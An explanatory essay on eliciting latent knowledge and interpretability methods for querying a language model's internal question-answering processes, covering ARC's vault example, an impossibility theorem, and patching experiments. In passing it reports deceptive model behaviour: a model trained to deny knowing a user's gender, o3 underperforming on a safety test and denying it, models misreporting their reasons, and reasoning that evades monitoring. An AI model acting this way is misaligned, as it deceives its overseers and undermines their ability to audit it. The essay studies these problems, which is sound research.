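# Asking an AI's internal question-answering processes what it believes

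## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Language models are computer systems trained to continue text, and most people use them as assistants that answer questions. A model's answer can differ from the information its computation relies on. One family of proposals would bypass the answer. A model doing any complicated task presumably has to settle smaller questions along the way, such as whether the user is a beginner or whether a file exists, and some part of its computation must settle them. If investigators could find that part, give it a question of their own, and read the result before the rest of the model turns it into a reply, they might learn what the model takes to be true. Most of the tools for this come from interpretability, the study of how trained networks work. The underlying problem predates these proposals and is called eliciting latent knowledge, which means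 getting at information that a model has and can use but does not report.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) gives a small, well-controlled example of the gap. The researchers further trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 500 first-person questions about health, lifestyle and similar topics. The replies always suited a user of one gender, female in one version, but none of the examples stated the user's gender. Extra examples taught the model to deny knowing it. When a user asks the trained model, "just between us", what the user's gender is, it replies that it has no information. Yet on new two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, it scores about as well as the original model does when the prompt states the gender. When the prompt doesn't state the gender, the original model does little better than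 guess.

The researchers put the denial there on purpose. A model deliberately given a known flaw or secret is called a model organism. It lets people check a detection method against the truth, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary models behave this way. Cywiński and colleagues cite an unplanned case from Schoen and others (2025), in which OpenAI's o3 model strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied doing so.

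Asking a model the same question again is a weak check on its first answer, because the same process produces both answers. Even so, EleutherAI, a research group, describes some variation on asking the model what it thinks as the most common approach on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If training has shaped the process to deny something, a rephrased question will often get a rephrased denial, and if the two answers differ, nothing in them shows which one to believe. Asking the model to be honest has the same weakness. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) argues, a model trained to continue text will follow "tell me the truth" with whatever tends to follow those words, and people tend to use them when they expect a lie. The essay was discussing GPT-3. Later assistants get far more training in how to answer, though that training has its own difficulty,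 described below.

Some indirect ways of asking do work. The best technique Cywiński and colleagues tried was to write the start of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and let the model finish the sentence. This worked better than their methods for reading the model's internals. But they knew the secret, so they could tell a correct completion from an invented one. An auditor examining an ordinary model has no known answer to check the completion against.

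Asking a model to explain itself works less well. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers requested lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted a sentence in the model's reasoning instructing it to leave out an obvious entry. One version gave hatred of humans as the reason for omitting Einstein. The obvious entry appeared in over 99% of lists without the planted sentence. With it, the entry appeared in 26% of lists from DeepSeek-R1 and about 8% of those from two Qwen3 models. The researchers then asked why the entry was missing. When the planted reason was the hateful one, the three models acknowledged it in 5%, 18% and 1% of cases, and otherwise gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Disclosure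 was higher with milder reasons, reaching 71% in one model. These rates may be slightly low, because the follow-up questions seem to include runs where the model had ignored the planted sentence. Models may also treat planted reasons differently from reasons they arrive at themselves. Still, a model can act on a sentence in its own reasoning and then give a different account when asked.

Auditors could read a model's written reasoning instead of asking what it believes, but that reasoning may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to contain incriminating content, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading it. The evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI rates Astra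 as better aligned than its predecessor. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more afraid of the precedent, because Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, might spread and lead to models whose reasoning steps no human can read.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the standard statement of the problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and a search procedure picks actions whose footage they would rate well. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people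 can judge only the footage. Some sequences produce excellent footage by swapping the diamond for a fake or by tampering with the camera. In a simpler version from Astral Codex Ten, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens.

The predictor must in some sense register the photograph, since otherwise it could not forecast what the camera will show once it no longer shows the room. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them. They proposed asking the AI what is happening instead. They add a reporter, a second output that shares the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The training examples are situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.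 They hope the reporter will still answer correctly where people cannot check.

Two different reporters pass this training. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports whether they are inside the vault. The other is the human simulator, which uses the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

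T(x) is the direct translator's answer about a situation x, H(x) is the human simulator's answer, and y(x) is the label that people gave. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which is its total disagreement with y(x) over the training situations. Where people judge correctly, T(x) = H(x) = y(x), so both reporters have the same loss and training favours neither. Their answers differ only where the footage would fool a person, which is where the reporter was supposed to be useful. A single labelling mistake gives the human simulator the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator's correct answer counts as an error.

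It isn't clear that better labels would fix the method. Suppose the person operating the vault invents tricks that would fool an onlooker and then labels the results herself. This penalises a reporter that imitates the onlooker, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough human, who checks for every trick the operator might have thought of and fails only on tricks that no human would think of. Preferring simple reporters has a similar weakness. Translating the predictor's internal state should be simpler than imitating a person, since the predictor has already located the diamond, but if the predictor represents the world as atoms, finding the diamond among them could take more work than imitation.

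Christiano and colleagues deliberately reason about the worst case. They drop a training method once someone describes a coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely, and they leave open which of the two reporters real training would find. They also consider only questions with clear answers. In the comments on ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra explained that people need not be able to understand how the diamond was stolen, as long as they can understand that it is no longer in the room.

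### What feedback on answers can guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) turned the argument into a theorem. The paper describes the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. A question is about one variable, Y, such as whether a piece of code is correct, and the AI gives an answer, D, based on what it observes. The answer is truthful if it equals the value of Y. It is honest if it is the value that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable given those observations. An evaluator, human or automated, makes a best guess, E, at the value of Y and rewards the AI when D = E.

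Part of what they prove is encouraging. For a sufficiently capable AI that observes enough to settle the question, honest answers and true answers coincide, so an evaluator who is always right does reward honesty. The difficulty comes from evaluators who are sometimes wrong. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn their pattern, then every AI that does as well as possible in training gives the evaluator's answer in place of its own. (Friedl and colleagues call this an evaluation simulator; it is the human simulator with the evaluator no longer assumed to be human.)

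Their main theorem assumes that the developers have perfect feedback throughout training and that the evaluator would err in at least one situation outside it. The proof compares two goals, "give the most probable value of Y" and "match E". Both goals lead to the same answers during training, so an AI that pursues the second goal everywhere earns full marks. A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable AIs may therefore produce that AI. This means that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

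The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, and attaches no probability to it. It depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, their procedure could return either AI. Real training might favour honesty or work against it, and the theorem would not apply to a developer with good evidence that it favours honesty. The theorem also assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. These two assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice, so the result holds even without any mismatch between human and machine concepts.

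It still leaves room for methods that examine the model's internal computation. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, but the first uses the predictor's record of the tampering and the second uses a model of a person watching a screen. Someone who could follow the computation could in principle tell them apart without waiting for a case where their answers differ. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work but offer no solution themselves.

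A method that examines a model's internals still faces the same ambiguity if it learns what to look for from human-checked labels, since a detector trained to pick out true statements could instead pick out the statements people would accept. The main attraction of a process that the model already uses for its own purposes is that nobody rewarded it for satisfying a questioner. It presumably survived training because its answers helped the model predict or act, and frequent wrong answers would have made the model perform worse.

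### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list then passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the list; it reads it, computes something and adds the result, so that at each token position

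new list = old list + what attention adds + what the feed-forward part adds.

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, so later layers can use what an earlier layer computed. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's activation into a score for every possible next token.

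The feed-forward part works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads running in parallel. A head computes three shorter lists from the activation at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the head multiplies the query at t with the key at each position up to and including t, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The total is high when the query and key match. The head turns these totals into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted average of the values, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at t. For example, take the text "Mara hid the key in the tin. To get the key, Mara opened the". At the last token, a head's query might match the key at "tin", and the value there would carry the information the model needs to continue the text.

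Despite its name, a query in this technical sense is a list of numbers that one head in one layer uses to select positions, and it need not correspond to anything a person would call a question. A model would probably need many heads and several layers to determine whether a camera still shows the room.

Researchers have three basic tools for working with activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from them. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the statement as true if the total passes a threshold. Researchers can also read activations without training on labelled examples of concealment. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) gives a model multiple-choice questions, takes the residual stream at the last token of each option, and tries to recover the option the model recognises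 as correct when its stated answer is wrong. The last token worked best, far better than the first. Cywiński and colleagues converted mid-layer activations directly into the words they favoured, and found strong signs of "female" while their model was denying any knowledge of the user's gender, although they chose the published examples for clarity.

Reading a model's activations can show that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The other tools test this by changing the activations. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction, called the steering vector, to the activations during a run and check whether the model's behaviour shifts as expected. In activation patching, they run the model on two different inputs and copy an activation from the first run into the second, which then continues. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, the copied activation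 carried something that the output depended on.

### The argument

Hijacking an internal question-answering process would combine these tools to make the model work out the answer to a question it might otherwise never have worked on, and leave that answer where somebody can read it. This is more ambitious than probing, which can recover only what the model has already worked out. The idea resembles proposals to redirect an AI's internal search towards a different goal. The argument for it needs six premises.

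1. The model answers questions for its own use. Somewhere in its computation it forms something that functions as a question, obtains an answer and passes it to later steps. A model might get by on a great many special-purpose shortcuts instead, and then there would be nothing general to put a question to.

2. Investigators can find the place where the model holds the question. They need to know which layers and token positions carry it, and to separate it from everything else in the same stream.

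3. A question put there gets answered. The process has to respond to the inserted question as it would to one of the model's own, even if nothing else in the run calls for it.

4. The investigators' question can be expressed in the format the process accepts. "Is the diamond in the vault?" has to become a pattern of numbers that means the same thing to the model, which may have no concept matching "diamond" or "vault".

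5. What comes back is what the model believes. Models also represent what a character in a story thinks, what a document claims and what a typical reader would say. The answer has to be the one the model would itself rely on.

6. The answer is not bent by what the model wants people to hear. If the pressures that shape its replies also reach the internal process, investigators have only moved the interview to another room.

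If all six premises hold, anyone who reads the answer learns what the model believes about the question, whatever it would have said aloud. Some failures of these premises are easier to notice than others, which affects how much to trust a demonstration that appears to succeed. Investigators who insert a question in the wrong place, or into a model with no internal question-answering process, will often get noise or no effect, and will notice. But they can still get a clear answer if the question's meaning changes when it is inserted, if the process reports what a typical reader would think, or if it has learned to conceal. They could not detect any of these three faults from the answer alone.

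## What counts as an internal question-answering process

The proposal needs a part of the model's computation that meets four conditions stricter than a loose reading of the first premise, which almost anything satisfies. For example, on the loose reading a thermostat could count as asking whether the room is cold.

1. Separation: it represents the question apart from the material the question is about, so that someone could change one and leave the other alone.
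2. Reuse: the same process answers many different questions.
3. Delivery: it passes the answer to later steps, which do something further with it.
4. Influence: those later steps depend on the answer, so that changing it changes what follows.

We can write the process as a function f that takes a question q and some material m and returns an answer a = f(q, m). Later steps then compute g(a, c), where c is whatever else they use. Hijacking means replacing q with the investigators' own question q* and reading f(q*, m). Separation makes this possible, and reuse gives some hope that f can handle q*. Delivery and influence matter for trusting the result, because training puts no pressure on answers that g ignores.

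A lookup table can supply answers without counting as an internal question-answering process. Chess engines often carry an endgame table, which lists whether each position with only a few pieces left is won, lost or drawn. The engine uses the entries, and altering one could change its next move, so the table meets the conditions of delivery and influence. But its only input is the position. The people who built the table fixed the question (who wins from here?) when they computed the entries, so q can't be replaced with a different question.

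A model that maps situations straight to actions is even further from having an internal question-answering process. Suppose a driving model turns camera images into pedal movements and brakes at red lights. An onlooker might say it has worked out whether the light is red, but the model may not represent that answer separately from the braking. Alternatively, it may contain a red-light detector that feeds the brake. The detector would have delivery and influence, and a probe could read it, but it would answer only one question. Much of what probes find in language models could be like this. If so, investigators could read the answers the model already computes but could not ask for others.

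### Attention queries that carry a question

An attention head's query often encodes nothing like a question. For instance, a head that always attends to the previous token needs only a position. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes heads in Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, whose queries come much closer. The researchers gave the model a list of objects followed by a request such as "find the fruit". At the last token of the prompt, certain heads in the middle layers attended to the fruit. The researchers saved those heads' queries and patched them into a run with a different list, where the prompt asked for a vehicle. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, and in 86% of cases the model ranked it above every other item.

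The queries still worked 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit, so they encoded the question rather than a copied answer. They also worked across languages and list formats. Adding the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle" produced a query that selected items of either type, with 65% success. The same 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the model's total, could select people by profession almost as well as they selected objects by type. These results are good evidence of separation and some evidence of reuse. In a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model has to give the option that matches the chosen item, disabling the responsible heads cut accuracy from 100% to 0.4%, which suggests delivery and influence too.

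The range of questions is limited. Success fell to about 50% for nationality and 4% for finding a word that rhymes. Disabling the relevant heads left the model's accuracy near 99% when it had to say whether a list contained an item of some type, so it evidently answers that question in some other way. That question is close to the one an auditor would most like to ask about the diamond.

The order of the prompt also matters. When the request came before the list, patching the queries had almost no effect, apparently because the model had already checked each item as it read it and marked the ones that matched. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by adding the mark to an item that matched neither the original request nor the patched one, and the model chose that item. So the same model can keep a question and apply it after reading the list, or apply it while reading and keep only the answers,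 in which case an investigator can't replace the question once the list has been read.

### Recalling a fact

Completing "Beats Music is owned by" uses information stored in the model's weights, while finding an item in a list uses information in the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the standard account of how models recall stored facts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, both small and old by today's standards. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts it completed correctly and blocked parts of the computation to see which ones recall depended on. Each prompt had a subject (Beats Music), a relation (owned by) and an attribute to supply (Apple). Recall roughly followed three steps.

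First, the early feed-forward layers add many facts about the subject to the stream at the subject's last token. By the later layers, nearly half of the 50 words this activation promoted most were related to the subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

Next, attention carries the relation to the last token of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer. Experiments that blocked the last token from attending to other words showed that the relation arrives before the subject. Blocking the relation words lowered the answer's probability most in earlier layers, by 35–45%, while blocking the subject lowered it most in later layers, by up to 60%.

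Finally, attention heads at the last token select the requested attribute from everything stored about the subject. They have to select it because the right answer came only about 1,000th when words were ranked by the subject's activation. In GPT-2, attention updates put the eventual answer first in 68% of prompts, compared with 31% for feed-forward updates, so the account fits most cases but not all.

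The relation plays the part of q and the subject the part of m. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested whether the two can be separated. In one example, a model completes "the capital of France is" while its last token is patched with an activation from a prompt about the language of Japan. If the patch carries a finished answer, the model should output "Japanese". If it carries only the relation, the model should apply it to its own subject and output "French". At the best middle layer of each of four models, the model applied the relation to its own subject in 79–86% of cases and copied the donor prompt's answer in at most 11%. Patches at later layers mostly produced the donor's answer. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, the prompts were simple fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the comparison covered only six pairs of relations. Within those limits, the result directly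 shows that a question can be moved without its subject and answered about another.

"Recall" may involve several mechanisms working at once. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies relation heads, which attend to the relation and largely ignore the subject. When the model is asked for a capital, these heads raise the scores of capitals in general, and other parts of the model have to favour the right one. This helps explain why wrong answers of the right type often appear among a model's top guesses. It also suggests that the model could give a plausible answer about a subject it represents poorly, which would make the process less useful to investigators who want to question it. Preliminary results suggested that the heads' effects depend more on the subject in larger models.

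Recalling a single fact has a more basic shortcoming as an example. The model outputs the answer directly as the next word, so nothing inside the model has to use it. Something inside the model has to use the answer only when the fact is a step towards working out something else.

### Two-step recall

Completing the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires such a step. To arrive at Austin, a model would presumably work out that Dallas is in Texas, although the prompt doesn't ask it to name the state. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They built a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers out of 30 million features, which are units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped which features strengthened which others on this prompt. In the resulting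 diagram, called an attribution graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and features for "capital" strengthened features for saying a capital. The Texas features and the features for saying a capital together made "Austin" more likely.

Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers checked it by changing the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the tendency to say a capital stayed mostly intact, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed mostly intact, and the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the intermediate answer, Texas, with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so the later steps had used whichever state was there. Swapping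 in places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger push. The researchers suggest this is because those features fit the surrounding computation less naturally.

A similar swap can change the operation instead of the answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the same study, describes how replacing "antonym" with "synonym" inside the model made it complete "the opposite of small is" with "little".

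The Dallas example meets the conditions of delivery and influence very well. It is less informative about separation and reuse, because the graphs are computed with the model's attention patterns held fixed, and attention probably selects the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also chose which cases to present, and their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graph contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin as well as the one through Texas, so some of the answer came from association.

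Such shortcuts make correct answers weak evidence of two-step reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly because it had seen her name near "United States", or by guessing a common host. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) report that in the language models they fine-tuned, correct two-step answers consistently coincided with a direct link from subject to answer. This is some evidence against the two-step picture, although a direct link could form alongside a longer route, as it did in Haiku.

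Made-up facts offer a cleaner test, since a model can't have seen the answer before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained several models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that required two of them. The models failed, but they could succeed when combining one invented fact with one real one, which shortcuts can't explain. Even with familiar facts, small models are unreliable at combining them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 two-step chains. The models knew nearly every individual fact but got only 11 or 12 of the combined questions right on the first phrasing. They often gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, instead of using it for the next step.

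Some models can also find the intermediate step when no words in the prompt point to it. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses puzzles that list a few pairs like "Lausanne, Bern" and then give "Oshawa". The right answer is Ottawa, but the prompt doesn't say that the task involves countries or capitals. The paper's evidence suggests that models first represent the country, and rely on that representation more as the number of example pairs grows. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a Canadian flag to a model that also takes images and asked which administrative division contained the country's capital. Altering the model's representation of the country changed both the capital and the division in its reply, from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The same kind of change failed when the question was about the code of an airport serving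 the capital.

The clearest results come from small models that researchers train for the purpose. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that run the same four layers repeatedly, a small-scale relative of GPT-6 Astra's looped design. The networks had learned a set of artificial facts and had to follow chains of them, after training only on the final answer. In this test, the chains were ten steps long. At one token position, the researchers replaced the part of the activation that encoded the current entity in the chain. Within one more loop, the following entities changed to match, and then the final answer changed too. As a control, the researchers took the replacement from a chain that had reached the same entity through different facts. If the later steps used the entity itself, this should make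 no difference, and the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

The process looks less orderly when large models follow long chains of facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied real questions with up to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They copied activations into a separate prompt that got the model to describe them, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity showed up. For four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer appeared at the prompt's last token around layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate entity appeared at the subject around layer 6. A strict sequence of questions and answers would produce the opposite order. They propose that the model recalls many loosely relevant facts early and that later layers select among them. They didn't see this reversal in two-step questions, and the model may not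 use an entity that shows up early. Still, the results make it risky to assume that models handle longer chains as a series of internal questions with an answer to each.

### Planners and written questions

An agent that plans is a more promising place to look than a model completing sentences. In ARC's vault example, each time the search procedure considers a sequence of actions, it in effect queries the predictor for what the camera would show if the AI took them. The actions are the question, the footage so far is the material, and the search uses the predicted footage to choose what the AI does. The same predictor serves every candidate plan, so all four conditions hold. However, the predictor accepts only questions of the form "what would the camera show if I did this?" Investigators who want to know whether the diamond is still there would have to ask indirectly, perhaps by proposing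 that a robot arm weigh it. Even then, the answer would be a prediction of the footage, including any effects of tampering.

The reasoning that models write out also includes questions for them to answer, such as "Does this function ever return null?" or "Did the user mean the other file?" Separation and reuse are easy to achieve here, because the question is a string of words and the whole model is available to answer it. Investigators can also type in their own questions. Influence needs checking, because a written step may have no effect on the answer. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), a model asked for the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse might write that the spouse is Justin Bieber but arrive at Pattie Mallette without using that fact. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a way to check this. The model works through chains of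 facts about invented words, stating each intermediate result, and the experimenters replace the activations behind one stated result with those for a different entity. If the step matters, the final answer should change to the one the new entity implies, and the same patch at an unrelated position should have no effect.

Even when written questions pass such a test, they fall short of the proposal's aim. The process that answers them also writes the model's replies, so any training that changed the replies may have affected that process too.

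### The same plan applied to search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a proposal of the same form about search, the process of finding a plan that achieves a goal. He assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process that takes a goal as an input, and that the AI's internal concepts roughly match human ones. Developers with very good interpretability tools would find the search process and the AI's own representation of the goal they wanted, such as doing what the user intends, then set that goal as the input. They would still have to choose a good goal, but they would no longer have the problem of the AI learning a different goal from the one they trained it for.

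Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that such a process probably won't exist in the systems that matter. He thought that predicting one meant making a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with fairly weak arguments behind it. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on how those plans were generated, and a new goal might not change that. If the AI had only ever pursued one goal, training would probably have fitted its rules of thumb to that goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose endgame table would be useless to someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible.

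Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to try every option, because a program can derive rules of thumb from the problem itself. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide, wherever the start and exit are. He expected many such rules to depend more on the environment than on the goal. He also expected search to call itself on smaller problems. It would then have to accept new goals all the time, and developers would replace only the top-level goal. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason for the plan to fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to their training, with search in a minor role.

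Internal question-answering processes may not exist either, but experiments on recall partly address this doubt. They show models answering small questions, and in a few cases researchers have moved the question without moving its material. They don't show a single process that would accept any question. The results fit at least as well with a collection of narrow processes, each handling a certain type of fact.

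Shah's point about fitted rules of thumb also applies here, but less severely. The endgame table doesn't help with hoarding pawns, but it still correctly shows who wins. Similarly, a recall process that training has fitted to common questions can still answer those correctly for an investigator, though it may give plausible but wrong answers to unusual ones. Partial success is also more useful here than in redirecting a search. Shah noted that redirecting a search can't make use of weak interpretability tools, and Wentworth himself wrote that aiming a superintelligence at not quite the right target would be fatal. But a process that answered only a tenth of an auditor's questions would be useful if those answers were known to be reliable.

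Wentworth's argument from repeated calls applies best to looped models, where the result of one recall can return to the same layers as the subject of the next. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, so if it works out the intermediate answer too late, the layers that hold the next fact have already run. Consistent with this, earlier studies cited by Liu and colleagues found that copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones improved answers to multi-step questions. An ordinary transformer may therefore answer an internal question only if the question arises by a certain layer.

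## Finding where a model holds the question

The second premise was that investigators can find where a model holds the question. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023), one of the broadest searches so far, studied 18 open models, from GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) to the largest Llama 2 (70 billion). These models are now several generations old. Also, people had written the questions into the prompt, which makes them easier to track than questions a model might pose for itself.

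### Requests and contexts

Variengien and Winsor describe every prompt as a request R applied to a context C, and write the correct answer as R(C). In one of their prompts, the context is a short story about Christopher, a veterinarian in Valencia, and the request is "What is the city of the story?" They record the context as a table:

| Name | Role |
|---|---|
| Valencia | City |
| Christopher | Main character |
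| veterinarian | Character's job |

They write the request like a database query:

SELECT Name FROM Context WHERE Role = City

The result is Valencia. The model sees only the story and the question in English. Researchers can use the table and the query to work out what the answer would be if they asked the same question about a different story.

They built 15 tasks in this form and named the collection ORION. Some tasks are questions about stories. In others, the model has to recall a fact, find a quantity in a maths problem, choose a Python variable of the right type, complete a translation or continue a pattern of random letters. Within each task, every request makes sense for every context, different requests about the same context have different answers, and every answer is a single token. One output token is therefore enough to show which question the model answered and about which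 text.

### Moving a question between stories

Suppose a second prompt is about Michael, an architect in Cusco, and asks for the main character's name. Both prompts end with the same words, "The answer is". The researchers run the Valencia prompt and save the residual stream at its last token at some layer L. Then they run the Cusco prompt, but replace its own activation at the last token and layer L with the saved one:

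output = M(x₂ | z_L ← z_L(x₁))

M is the model, x₁ is the Valencia prompt, x₂ is the Cusco prompt, and z_L is the residual stream at the last token and layer L. The later layers continue from the saved activation. They can also still attend to the earlier tokens of the Cusco prompt, which contain Michael's story and the question about his name. The output could be any of three answers:

- "Michael", or R₂(C₂). The patch has made no difference, and the model answers the second prompt as usual.
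- "Cusco", or R₁(C₂). The patch has carried the question about the city but not the story it came with, and the model has answered it about Michael's story.
- "Valencia", or R₁(C₁). The patch has carried a finished answer, and the later layers simply output it.

Only "Cusco" shows that the investigators have found the question. Variengien and Winsor call this result request-patching.

In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, all three answers appeared, in the order one would expect if the model works out the question before it looks up the answer. Patches before layer 13 changed nothing. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the transplanted question about the new story as accurately as it answers ordinary questions. After layer 27, it gave the first prompt's answer, with over 80% of the probability it normally gives to a correct answer. (The paper's written definitions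 of the boundary layers seem to swap the labels for the first and last of these outcomes, but its results are clear.)

Accuracy on the transplanted question rose abruptly from chance to normal between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor doubt that a single layer could interpret a question. They suggest that the model interprets it gradually at the question's own tokens, and that attention then copies the result to the last token. If so, the interpreted question reaches the last token at layer 15, and an investigator might also be able to intercept it earlier, at a different token.

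### How widely the pattern holds

The researchers ran the same experiment on every model and task, keeping the 106 model-task pairs in which the model normally got more than 70% of answers right. In 98 of them, the correct answer to the transplanted question reached at least 70% of its normal probability when the transplant was made at the best layer. For the story questions, the effective layers usually lay between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. These layers were about the same in the two Falcon models trained to follow instructions as in the original versions. This is mildly encouraging for using tools developed on a base model to study the assistant trained from it.

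The activation also seems to carry the meaning of a question, not just its wording or place in the prompt. Request-patching still worked on a mixed set of prompts, where the saved activation might come from a prompt with the question before the story and go into one with the question after it.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds a similar order in another kind of task, where a Llama model counts forward from a day of the week. The number of days to add reaches the last token at about layer 15, and the starting day seems to arrive around layer 18, when the answer also begins to appear. Because the number always arrives first, the last token never holds the starting day on its own, so someone patching there could replace the number separately but not the day.

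These results support the second premise for a limited range of questions. In the main experiments, each story had only three possible questions, about the city, the character's name and the character's job. The patch might therefore carry little more than a choice among those three, whereas an investigator's question may not belong to any set of options the model has learned.

The translation task looks more demanding, because the request is an unfinished French sentence and the model has to find the matching English sentence to supply the missing name. In Llama 2, the transplanted request had its strongest effect at layer 42, as in simpler tasks. But each version of the task uses one article with different names filled in, so a patch could succeed by carrying only the missing name's position in the article and nothing about the sentence's meaning. The stories are better evidence on whether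 a patch carries meaning, because they introduce their details in varying orders.

Variengien and Winsor also score how well the whole three-stage account fits each model and task. The score exceeds 85% in 91 of the 106 model-task pairs. This adds less evidence for the account than it seems to, because two of the three experiments in the score use layers the researchers selected for giving the expected answer.

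Request-patching mostly failed on one task in large models. The prompt lists pairs of random strings, such as "wFCJI:CCwti", several times in different orders, then gives the first half of a pair for the model to complete. The request is the half-pair and the context is the list. Smaller models showed the usual pattern, but at earlier layers than in other tasks.

The researchers think this happens because copying the half-pair to the last token and finding its match are both very simple operations. A large model has many attention heads in each layer, so it may do both several times in overlapping layers. No single layer would then hold the question before the model had started to answer it. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, a larger model could be harder to question this way even when it is better at the task, and the difficulty would be worst for the simplest lookups.

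### One process or many parts

The layer results might suggest that the second half of the model contains a single reusable module for answering questions. To check this, Variengien and Winsor looked at individual attention heads and feed-forward layers in Pythia-2.8b as it answered questions about stories, including new questions about the season and the time of day.

They used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. Ordinary patching replaces a component's output for every later component that uses it, so the effect may come from a later component reacting to the change. Path patching replaces the output along only one chosen route. They replaced each component's output along its direct route to the final scores for possible next tokens, using the output from a prompt with a different question. If the correct answer's lead over the answers to other questions shrank,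 the component had been directly helping the model choose the correct answer.

The researchers counted a component as important on a given prompt if it supplied more than 3% of the total effect. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of their important components. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt gave 73% to 83% overlap, depending on the number of replacement prompts, so noise explains only part of the variation between prompts. Differences in what the prompts asked don't fully explain it either. Questions about the city shared only 23% of their important components, and questions about the time of day, which had the highest overlap, shared 56%.

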